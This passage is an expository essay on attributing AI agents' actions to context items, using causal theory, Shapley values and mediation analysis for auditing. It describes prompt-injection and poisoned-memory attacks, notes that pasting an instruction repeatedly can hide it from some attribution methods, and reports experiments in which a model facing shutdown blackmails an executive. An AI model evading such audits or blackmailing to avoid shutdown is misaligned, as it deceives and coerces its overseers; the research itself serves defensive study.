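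The same is true of an agent's explanation, which the model also generates by sampling. Suppose that whenever the restocking note and Mara's message are both in the context and the agent orders paper, it writes that it is following the note. The agent orders paper with probability 0.75 when Mara's message is present and 0.5 when it is absent. By the bounds on the probability of necessity, at least 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third, of the orders made with her message present would not have happened without it, whatever coupling we choose. None of the explanations mentions her message. They may correctly identify a rule that justifies the order but omit something the order depended on.

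The stock-list update is better evidence because we can check when it occurs. When the agent has only Mara's message, it never updates the list. We should also check whether her message makes an update more likely. In the table it doesn't, since the probability is 0.5 with or without the message. If her message had raised that probability to 0.7, it would have helped cause some of the orders that came with an update. Schaffer makes the two spells independent for the same reason, so that Morgana's can't have helped Merlin's succeed. These checks cover many runs, so they support a conclusion about this run but don't prove it.

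### Whether there is a further fact

Some philosophers hold that each cause only contributes to the chance of the effect, which then either happens or doesn't. Hitchcock calls this picture a "probability pool". Paul Humphreys defends it in the case of a mouse that develops a tumour after exposure to two carcinogens. Both contributed to the chance of a tumour, and after that, he writes, "nothing else causal happens". Lewis likewise rejects the assumption that the effect either definitely would or definitely would not have occurred without one of its causes.

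Hitchcock gives an example where this seems right. A source emits vertically polarised photons, which a horizontal polariser always absorbs. Juan and Jennifer push the source at the same moment, and each push turns it by 30 degrees. A photon now has a probability of sin²(60°) = 0.75 of getting through, and one does. It would be a mistake to ask whether the photon got through because of Juan's push or Jennifer's.

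A single draw from a language model looks much like this, because the note and the message have both contributed to one distribution before the sampler draws from it. If the agent had only ordered the paper, it would be hard to say what could make the order due to the note rather than the message. Schaffer likewise sees no reason to believe in a further fact about which spell worked in a fairy tale where both are aimed only at the prince. In his overlapping cases, what happens to the king and the queen supplies that fact.

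It's less clear that the stock-list update does the same for the agent. Uranium and radium atoms are separate objects that decay independently, whereas the model processes both items together. A defender of the pool view could say that the order and the update came from the same distribution, to which both items contributed. The case for a further fact is stronger when the agent acts in several steps. If it first writes a plan based on the note and then carries it out, the plan is an intermediate event we can examine, like the bullet in flight.

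Hitchcock finds none of the replies to the vase example fully persuasive, but he thinks the pool view is right about some cases. The philosopher Christopher Clarke argues that intuitions shouldn't decide between theories of causation, because no coherent theory can match people's typical judgements about both backup causes and certain related cases.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Hitchcock considers a pregnant woman exposed to a chemical that raises the chance of a birth defect which can also occur without it. If the defect occurs, American courts ask whether the chemical caused it, but if the process is truly random and the pool view is correct, that question may have no answer beyond the change in probability. Similarly, a company that wants to blame Mara's message for an unnecessary paper order can show that the message raised the order's probability from 0.5 to 0.75, and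 that the update points to the note. Whether the message also helped cause this particular order depends on which theory of causation the company accepts.

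## When several items would each have been enough

The but-for test counts an item as a cause if the action would not have happened without it, and leave-one-out applies the same idea to probabilities. Both usually give sensible results, but they fail when the context contains a backup, meaning another item that would have been enough on its own.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier. It has read the invoice and the contract, which both give the supplier's account number. The agent makes the payment with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of the documents, and with probability 0.05 if it has neither. (These numbers are invented too.) Deleting either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.85.

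The bounds on the probability of necessity show the same contrast. Given that the agent paid, the chance that it would not have paid if only the invoice had been missing is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%, under any coupling, and the same bound holds for the contract. But the chance that it would not have paid if both had been missing is at least 1 − 0.05/0.9, or 94%. So the zeros correctly describe the two single deletions, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the documents didn't matter. An attacker could exploit that mistake by planting the same instruction twice.

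### Overdetermination and preemption

The payment is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more items are present and operating and each is enough for the action. In preemption, one item produces the action and thereby stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. Philosophers distinguish early from late preemption, and Jonathan Schaffer added a further kind of case, called trumping. An agent could produce all of them:

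- Early preemption: the agent opens the invoice, finds the account number and stops searching. Without the invoice, it would have gone on to open the contract. The contract never enters its context.
- Late preemption: two copies of the agent work on the same bill, one from the invoice and one from the contract, and both draft a payment. The copy with the invoice submits first, and the bank rejects the other payment as a duplicate. The backup runs almost to the end, and only the completed payment stops it.
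- Trumping: the user's message and the contract both give the number, and a rule tells the agent to prefer the user's. Nothing interrupts the contract's influence, but the message takes priority. In Schaffer's example, a major and a sergeant shout the same order, and the soldiers obey the major because of his rank.

Under the but-for test, no item counts as a cause in any of these cases, because the supplier would have been paid anyway. Yet most people would name the invoice or the user's message as the cause, not the contract.

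In early preemption, the result of a deletion depends on when we make it. If we delete the invoice just before the payment and keep the rest of the recorded context, the agent has neither document and pays with probability 0.05. If we delete it earlier and let the agent carry on, it finds the contract and pays with probability 0.9.

An auditor can detect trumping by changing items, but not by deleting them. The auditor can change the account number in the user's message and see whether the agent pays a different account, then do the same with the contract. If only the first change affects which account is paid, the message has priority. David Lewis used the same kind of comparison in his influence account of causation. The test assumes that the item with priority when the two conflict also has priority when they agree.

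### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition repairs the but-for test by letting us hold some facts fixed. As Halpern and Pass state it, equations determine the value of each variable, and X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not happen if we held W at its actual values and changed X to some other value.
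3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets condition 2.

X can be one variable or several taken together. If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test.

To model early preemption, we need variables for whether the invoice is available, whether the contract is available, whether the agent reads the contract, and whether it pays. The agent reads the contract only if there is no invoice, and it pays if it has the invoice or has read the contract. In the recorded run, it did not read the contract. If we hold the contract unread and remove the invoice, the agent doesn't pay, so the invoice is a cause. The contract is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing while the invoice is present, and we can't hold the invoice absent because it was present in the recorded run.

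The earlier example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle is a case of late preemption, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Halpern and Pass include a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. In fact it doesn't, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit.

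For the two copies of the agent, the corresponding variable is whether the bank accepted the payment based on the contract. The bank's log records this. An auditor who recorded only the two documents and the payment would instead model the case as overdetermination.

With overdetermination, the definition identifies the invoice and the contract together as the cause, rather than either one alone. If we remove only the invoice, the only other thing we can hold fixed is that the contract is present, and the agent still pays. The invoice therefore fails condition 2, and the contract fails it for the same reason. Removing both prevents the payment. Condition 3 rules out adding an irrelevant newsletter to the pair and calling all three the cause.

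Trumping is harder because the definition singles out the user's message only if the model includes a variable for whether the agent used the contract's number. As with Mara's message, a single tool call may contain no event that corresponds to this variable.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that holding variables at their actual values can look ad hoc, but they defend it as useful elsewhere, for instance in separating the ways an applicant's gender could affect a loan decision. Gender might affect both the applicant's salary and how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Holding the lender's view of reliability fixed isolates the effect through salary.

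For a sampled action, we must also include the sampler's noise in the model, so the choice of coupling matters again. Suppose the agent pays whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of paying. If the number was 0.3, the two documents together caused the payment. If it was 0.02, the agent would have paid without the documents, so they did not cause the payment.

### Necessary elements and shared responsibility

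Overdetermination arises in legal cases about fires. If two fires merge and destroy a house, and either would have been enough, neither person who started one is held responsible under the but-for test. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that all actually held.

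Under NESS, the invoice is a cause of the payment because the user's request, a working payment tool and the invoice are together enough for the payment, but the request and the tool alone are not. The contract is a cause for the same reason. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, only the two documents together are a cause.

NESS can also handle early and late preemption. In the early case, the agent never read the contract, so the set can't include the agent reading it. In the late case, the set for the contract would have to include the bill being unpaid, which was no longer true when the second payment arrived. But in the trumping case, both the message and the contract pass the test.

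Chance makes the test harder to apply. If the agent pays with probability 0.9, no set of documents is strictly sufficient for payment. Both documents count as causes if we treat a probability of 0.9 as sufficient, but neither does if we require 0.95.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility (2004) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. An item's responsibility is 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the item became a but-for cause. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, m is 0 for each of the six voters in the majority, so each has a responsibility of 1.

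When a context contains k copies of the account number, we have to delete k − 1 of them before the last one matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/k. For the invoice and the contract this is 1/2. The measure shares responsibility well, but it doesn't depend on how much the copies together changed the agent's probability. It would also work poorly as an alarm, because an attacker who pastes an instruction ten times lowers the responsibility of each copy to 1/10.

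### Shapley values

Shapley values do take the probabilities into account. If v(R) is the probability of the action when the context contains only the set of items R, and there are n items in all, item i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over R without i of [ |R|! · (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

An item's Shapley value is the average increase in probability from adding it, taken over all the orders in which the items could be added one by one. Two documents can be added in two orders. Adding the invoice first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.9, and adding it second leaves the probability unchanged, so its value is ½ · 0.85 + ½ · 0 = 0.425. The contract has the same value, and the two sum to the joint effect of 0.85. Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value gives credit to both documents.

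Now suppose the invoice gives only the account number, the contract gives only the bank's sort code, and the agent needs both to pay.

| | Either document is enough | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drop when we delete one | 0 | 0.85 |
| Rise when we add one to neither | 0.85 | 0 |
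| Drop when we delete both | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although the situations call for opposite decisions. A company that wants to stop such payments by withholding the invoice will fail in one case and almost always succeed in the other. Leave-one-out does distinguish them, with scores of 0 and 0.85. An auditor could also report the interaction between the documents,

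v(both) − v(invoice) − v(contract) + v(neither)

which is −0.85 when either is enough and +0.85 when the agent needs both.

### Experiments with repeated text

The failure of leave-one-out is easy to produce in practice. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on attacks against language models in *TracLLM*. In one set of tests, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document. In the other, they planted five false texts in a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts per question. Each instruction or false text could generally produce the attacker's answer alone. Each method then selected the five passages it ranked as most responsible for the answer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

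| Method | Share of named passages that were malicious, over six datasets |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.34 |
| Shapley values, estimated from 5 or 10 random orders | 0.68–0.82 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.75–0.98 |
| TracLLM | 0.78–0.98 |

Testing each passage alone does almost as well as TracLLM here, as we would expect from the table for the two documents. It does much worse when the answer needs two texts together. Wang and colleagues split an attack into one text that gave Bob's favourite phrase and another that told the model to output it. Testing each passage alone then found only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

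TracLLM divides the context into groups of passages, estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the K groups with the highest values, splits them in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. Within each estimate, it averages only the largest 20% of an item's contributions, because an item often adds nothing in most orders. It also combines several attribution methods by taking each passage's highest score. These changes help to find important items but don't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. In the payment example, the invoice's largest contribution is 0.85 in both columns.

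Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds all the responsible texts, up to K of them, in two idealised cases. In one, the model gives the answer if at least one of the texts is present, and in the other, it does so only if all of them are. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as a payment that requires either the invoice or both the contract and an email.

They also deleted the passages that TracLLM had named, which amounts to a but-for test on the whole group. With three injected instructions, the deletion reduced the attacks' success rate from 77–96% to at most 3%. They ran a similar test on a healthcare agent whose memory held 50 past experiences, three of them poisoned, and TracLLM found at least 98% of the poisoned ones. These are planted attacks with a known source, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary documents that happen to repeat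 each other.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated facts in ordinary documents. They tested questions from a benchmark about long PDFs, and for 19.5% of them, a full copy of a required fact appeared outside the place the benchmark marks as the source. For financial reports, the share was about half across both of their samples. Claude, an AI model, identified the copies, and two people who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies rather than invented ones.

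They then gave four models six pages that contained both the marked source and a copy. They covered the source with a grey box, or covered every known copy, and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Correct answers | Survived covering the source | Survived covering every known copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
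| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers survived the first change and failed under the second. Covering random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain this. But the samples are small, and two models failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. The check used facts with no known copy and required that no more than 20% of answers survive when the source was covered. For InternVL3, 20.4% survived, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, 28.4% did, mostly because the fact was still somewhere on the pages. Missed copies like these make the measured effect smaller.

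Yuan and colleagues also tried ContextCite, which repeatedly deletes random parts of the context and fits a linear model to the results. When a fact had a copy, the marked passage scored about a third as high as marked passages did when there was no copy. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. Because the method divided the credit among the copies, an auditor who looked only at the top few passages could miss the fact altogether.

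When the same fact appears in more than one region, covering one region tests whether the answer needs that region, and covering every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test identifies which copy the model read, so the experiment can't show whether a payment came from the invoice or the contract.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose another approach, RISE, which deliberately ignores repetition. It scores an item by how much information it adds about the output once we know the rest of the context. They want to keep an instruction from looking five times as important because it was pasted five times. But they note in a corollary that exact duplicates both score zero, since neither adds anything to the other. This doesn't fit their opening example, in which one person gives directions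 to a café, another repeats them, and the first is supposed to get the credit. It also contradicts their claim that adding a redundant item leaves the other scores unchanged. For example, if an invoice accounted for the whole payment, adding the contract would reduce the invoice's score to zero.

Their experiments don't show that RISE improves on leave-one-out. They mainly used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and added repeated or overlapping text that left the model's answer unchanged. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, they measured how much credit a method spread across the overlap. An attention-based method scored 0.84, while RISE and leave-one-out both scored 0.0139. On a similar measure for duplicated instructions, they report 0.50 for RISE in one place and between 0.06 and 0.10 in another, without explaining the difference. A low score also isn't clearly good if it means that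 neither copy got any credit.

### The cost of testing every combination

An exhaustive search would find all these patterns, but n items have 2ⁿ combinations. Liao and colleagues could score all 256 combinations of eight items. Twenty items have about a million, and 200 passages have about 10⁶⁰. Even testing only the pairs among 200 passages takes 19,900 runs, and this would miss a fact that appears three times.

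Estimating Shapley values from random orders takes much less computation. With 20 orders and 200 passages, it takes about 4,000 evaluations, and TracLLM's group search with K = 5 reduces this to roughly 1,200. On stories averaging 18,000 words, Wang and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per answer with TracLLM and more than 70 with ordinary Shapley estimates of similar accuracy. Eleven minutes is acceptable for investigating an attack afterwards but much too slow for a check before every action.

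Other shortcuts can bring back the original problem. To save time, AttriBoT, the leave-one-out method of Liu and colleagues, can first score whole paragraphs by deleting each in turn, then score sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. If two paragraphs each give the account number, both score zero, and the method may discard them without scoring their sentences.

If an auditor suspects copies, it takes less work to find them first and then delete them together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model state the fact, search for passages that might repeat it and check each one. Covering the passages the model found had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated ones, although the model found only about half of the pages with copies across the full documents. A simpler rule, which covered every passage containing the same key words or numbers, removed the answers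 at least as effectively. But it covered three times as much area, and most of the extra passages were not copies.

An auditor can also start with a large group of items whose deletion prevents the payment and restore them one at a time, deleting an item again if restoring it brings the payment back. This takes one evaluation per item and ends with a minimal set, as condition 3 of the Halpern–Pearl definition requires, but there may be other minimal sets that it doesn't find. The method also depends on added items never making the payment less likely, which isn't true if one document gives the account number and another warns that the number is fraudulent.

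## Influence that passes through the agent's own steps

The timing of a deletion mattered in the payment example because the agent could still find a backup, but it can also matter when there is none. Agents write notes, make plans and run searches, and these usually stay in the context. An item can change one of these steps, which can then change the action, even if the item itself no longer has any effect by then.

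Suppose an agent looks after a company's website. It reads a forum post saying that a certain plug-in is unsafe, and some steps later it has to decide whether to remove that plug-in. In between, it may write itself a note that the plug-in is unsafe. It writes the note with probability 0.8 if it has read the post and 0.1 if it hasn't. It then removes the plug-in with probability 0.6 if the note is in its context and 0.1 if not, and the post makes no further difference. (These are invented numbers again.) The probability of removal is:

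- With the post: 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.50
- Without the post: 0.1 · 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.15

The post therefore raises the probability of removal by 0.35. But suppose an auditor takes a run in which the agent wrote the note. The auditor deletes the post just before the decision and keeps everything else, including the note. The probability of removal in that run is 0.6 with or without the post, so the post's leave-one-out score is zero.

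### Total, direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists have the same problem when an exposure works partly by changing an intermediate variable. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) considers how to separate the exposure's direct effect from the part that passes through that variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, gives general definitions. Let x be the context with the post and x′ the context without it, let m be whether the agent wrote the note, and let y be the removal of the plug-in.

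- The total effect is the change in the action's probability when we alter the item and let the agent sample everything after it afresh: TE = P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x′)).
- The controlled direct effect is the change when we alter the item but set the note to a value we have chosen: CDE(m) = P(y | do(x, m)) − P(y | do(x′, m)).
- The natural direct effect is the change when we add the post at the decision but leave the note as it would have been without the post: NDE = Σ [P(y | x, m) − P(y | x′, m)] · P(m | x′), summed over m.
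- The natural indirect effect is the change when we withhold the post at the decision but supply the note as it would have been with the post: NIE = Σ P(y | x′, m) · [P(m | x) − P(m | x′)], summed over m.

The last two formulas assume that nothing else affects both the note and the decision. In the example, both kinds of direct effect are zero, and the natural indirect effect is 0.6 · 0.7 − 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.35, which equals the total effect.

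Controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with that drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would not have taken aspirin. But if we give the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the drug makes a difference, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

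Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. In another of Pearl's examples, a contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly but also lower the risk of it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. Similarly, a forum post might advise the agent to remove a plug-in but also prompt a search that turns up reassuring reports. The total effect could then be close to zero even though the post strongly affected how the agent reached its decision.

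### Two ways to replay a run

Teacher-forced replay reruns one decision on an altered context while keeping the agent's recorded earlier actions. It measures a controlled direct effect, with every intermediate step set to its recorded value. For the plug-in, the post's measured effect is zero. Run-forward replay restarts from a chosen step and lets the agent sample all later steps again. If an auditor deletes the post where it entered the context, restarts there many times, and compares these runs with runs that keep the post, the difference is the total effect of 0.35. If the auditor restarts after the note, the result is zero again, because the note is already part of the recorded history.

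The total effect of 0.35 and the direct effect of zero matter for different decisions. A company deciding whether its agent should read forums needs the total effect. An employee who finds the post halfway through a run and wants to know whether deleting it then will protect the plug-in needs the direct effect. Because the direct effect is zero, deleting the post alone will not help, and the employee has to delete the note too.

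Keeping the recorded steps can also exaggerate an item's influence. Suppose the note reads only "remove the unsafe plug-in", and the plug-in's name appears only in the post. Without the post, the agent sometimes writes the same note after a general security alert. It then has to guess which plug-in is unsafe, so the note raises the probability of removal only from 0.1 to 0.2. The other probabilities stay the same.

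| Effect of the post on removal | Note names the plug-in | Note relies on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Controlled direct effect, with the note | 0 | 0.40 |
| Controlled direct effect, without the note | 0 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 0.04 |
| Natural indirect effect, by Pearl's definition | 0.35 | 0.07 |

In a run that contains the note, teacher-forced replay now gives 0.40, slightly more than the total effect. Deleting the post leaves the agent with a note that refers to something missing, and without the post the agent would have had such a note in only one run in ten.

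The natural effects in the right-hand column add up to 0.11, short of the total of 0.39, because neither includes the effect that the post and the note have only in combination. Other researchers define the natural indirect effect with the item present at the decision. By that definition it is 0.7 · (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.35, and adding the natural direct effect of 0.04 gives the total. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) uses this definition and notes that Robins and Greenland originally called these effects "pure" and that Pearl renamed them "natural". The share of the post's influence that passed through the note is therefore 18% or 90%, depending on which definition an auditor uses.

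### What an agent makes easier

In medicine, natural effects are controversial because they combine two situations that can't both happen to one patient. To find the natural direct effect of a drug, we would have to give patients the drug but keep their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. Robins and Greenland show that randomising the exposure (here, the drug) is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. If the exposure and the intermediate (here, aspirin) interact, randomising both is not enough either. Pearl obtains the average effects by also assuming that a patient's response to each combination of drug and aspirin is independent of how much aspirin that patient would choose to take. Naimi et al. (2014) give the need for such "cross-world" assumptions as one reason natural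 effects are hard to interpret.

The assumption is much more plausible for an agent. If each step uses fresh random draws, the note and the decision are connected only through the context. An investigator can run the agent many times without the post, collect its notes, insert them into contexts that contain the post, and measure how often the agent removes the plug-in. This estimates the average effect over many runs but doesn't determine the effect in any particular run.

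### The recanting witness

We might also want to divide the indirect effect among routes. Suppose the agent can search for reports about the plug-in. The results stay in its context, where they can affect the decision directly, and the agent may also summarise them in a note. A company thinking of disabling notes might ask how much of the post's influence passes through the search and then through the note.

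To isolate that route, we need the note to be as it would have been with the post, and the search results in the context to be as they would have been without it. The agent would have to make two different searches in the same run. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a step like this search a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it would have to be different for different later steps. A step R is a recanting witness if we want to measure a path that runs from the item through R to the action, but leave out another path from R to the action.

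"Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects" proves that when there is a recanting witness, even a complete set of experiments can't determine the effect along the chosen path. The proof constructs two models that behave identically in every experiment. We can adapt it to two versions of the website agent, each with three equally likely noise values that determine whether it searches.

| Noise value | Version 1, without the post | Version 1, with the post | Version 2, without the post | Version 2, with the post |
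|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no search | search | search | search |
| 2 | search | no search | search | no search |
| 3 | search | no search | no search | no search |

Both versions search in two thirds of runs without the post and in one third of runs with it, perhaps because the post seems to have answered the question already. The agent writes a note if and only if it has searched. It always removes the plug-in if its context contains search results or a note, and otherwise removes it with probability 1/2. Without the post, both versions therefore remove the plug-in with probability 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6.

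We now combine the results from the world without the post and the note from the world with it. In version 1, at least one of the two is always present, so the agent is certain to remove the plug-in and the effect along this route is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In version 2, both are missing at noise value 3, so the probability is 5/6 and the effect is zero. We cannot learn which version we have by running the agent, however many times, because that depends on how its searches with and without the post pair up. This is the coupling problem from the courier booking, but here it affects an average over all runs as well as the verdict on a single run. An investigator could draw the two searches independently, which gives an effect of 1/18, but this too is a choice of coupling.

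*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) lists which routes can be separated when there are two intermediate steps. In our example, the post could affect the decision directly, through the search alone, through the note alone, or through the search and then the note. Under standard assumptions, we can compute the effect of the direct route, the effect of the route through the note alone, and the combined effect of the two routes that include the search, but we can't separate those two.

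In a long run, nearly every step is a potential recanting witness, since it stays in the context and every later step can use it. Avin and colleagues identify which path-specific effects experiments can measure when separate steps have independent noise. Each of these effects is equivalent to one in which we switch off only some of the links that leave the item. For an agent, this means showing the post at some steps and hiding it at others, such as showing it while the agent searches and writes its note, then hiding it at the decision. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation on similar grounds, without cross-world counterfactuals, so that randomised trials could test its claims.

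### Influence through other agents

The intermediate steps may also belong to someone else, such as a second agent or a person who approves actions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because the clinician would have reacted to it differently. To isolate the influence that passes through the clinician, they use three alternative worlds:

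1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and we record what the clinician does from then on.
2. The AI makes its original recommendation, and we record what the AI does from then on.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation, but the clinician takes the later actions from world 1 and the AI takes its later actions from world 2.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in the outcome between worlds 3 and 2. An ordinary path-specific effect compares only two worlds and can miss this effect. Suppose the clinician looks only at the patient's condition and ignores the AI's recommendations. A different recommendation could still change that condition, and therefore the clinician's later decisions, but the most natural path-specific effect would always be zero.

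Except over very short horizons, agent-specific effects also have a recanting witness, so Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption called noise monotonicity. It fixes an order for each variable's possible values and requires that, in any given context, a higher noise value never leads to an earlier value in that order. Inverse-CDF sampling, one of the couplings used for the courier booking, has this property. The assumption makes the effect computable for a recorded run, but the answer depends on the order, as it did for the courier, and any order is compatible with any set of probabilities.

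The method was tested on six simulated agents that move up, down or straight on through a graph. Assuming the wrong order for these moves could make the estimates much less accurate. Reversing the correct order did little harm, as we would expect, because a reversed order pairs up the same draws. These agents had only three moves to order, whereas a language-model agent chooses among notes, emails and commands, which have no obvious order.

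In a simulation of the sepsis case, some changes to the AI's actions would very probably have turned a failed treatment into a success. At one setting of the clinician's trust in the AI, nearly 40% of these changes had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An auditor who looked only at the total effect might blame the AI for an outcome that depended largely on how the clinician responded.

### A hint that outlasts its removal

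In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this type on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer (such as a remark that a professor favours option B) and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

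They then cut each chain after every sentence, added the part before the cut to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. The hinted answer became more common as they included more of the chain, usually rising gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint was no longer in the context, so it could influence the continuations only through the reasoning the model had written with it, which is close to a natural indirect effect.

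Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning": the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. This kind of influence is hard to audit because there may be no single sentence that shows it.

The curve rises partly because of how they chose the chains. Every chain ended in the hinted answer, so a long enough extract was likely to lead to that answer. Extracts from a chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably do the same. The experiment shows that the text can carry the bias without the hint, but not how much of an average chain's content is due to the hint. They also selected questions on which the hint worked, whereas in earlier research such hints left the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time.

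A second experiment estimated how much of a total effect passes through the reasoning text. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and only the name on each résumé was changed to suggest different genders and ethnicities. In a regression, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence than the transplants because it comes from observed associations rather than resampling.

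### Sentences that come back

After a step is deleted from a run, the agent may write the same thing again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that a company will shut it down at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

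Their basic measure of a sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of final outcomes when the sentence is kept and the distribution when the model writes something different in its place. The six possible outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. They then measured resilience, the number of times they had to resample before a sentence's content stopped reappearing, and recalculated importance using only continuations in which that content never came back.

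Statements about self-preservation, such as declaring survival the main goal, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their recalculated importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans, such as a decision to email the executive and threaten to expose the affair, were more important. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are mostly rationalisations, but don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no role, since the model's internal computation may not match its text.

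The recalculated measure has its own weakness because it selects continuations by what happens after the edit. If a plan to blackmail never reappears, the agent has probably decided to do something else, so part of the plan's large measured effect comes from how the continuations are selected. The measure also uses a similarity score to judge whether two sentences have the same content, which has the usual problems of grouping text by meaning.

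### Steps the agent would not have written

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves into it. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have produced the sentence at that point. They compared these with on-policy edits, for which they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and chose those with the meaning they wanted. The inserted sentences expressed attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern, and might have discouraged the model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing.

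Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, whether handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The agent's immediate reactions to the two kinds of sentences differed less.

| Inserted sentence | Ignored (blackmail) | Changed the plan (blackmail) | Ignored (maths) | Changed the plan (maths) |
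|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Sampled on-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the maths problems, the model ignored on-policy sentences more often than any other kind, so the advantage of on-policy edits depends on the task. The sampled sentences may also fit the situation more specifically than a general remark about being unsure. That could explain some of the difference, regardless of whether the model would plausibly write them.

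Teacher-forced replay can create the same kind of mismatch. If an auditor deletes the forum post but keeps a plan that quotes it, the agent may disregard the plan because the quoted post is missing. The replay would then measure the agent's response to an inconsistent history rather than the post's ordinary influence. The transplanted chains in the hint experiment probably avoided this because none of them mentioned the hint. An auditor can at least check how likely the agent is to write the recorded steps in the altered context, and treat the replay with caution if that probability is near zero.

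### Facts the agent could have found elsewhere

Sometimes a recorded step contains the same information as an item but may not depend on it. The agent's note that the plug-in is unsafe could have come from the forum post or from the developer's website. If the note restates the post's claim in the agent's own words, it is unclear whether it still carries the post's influence.

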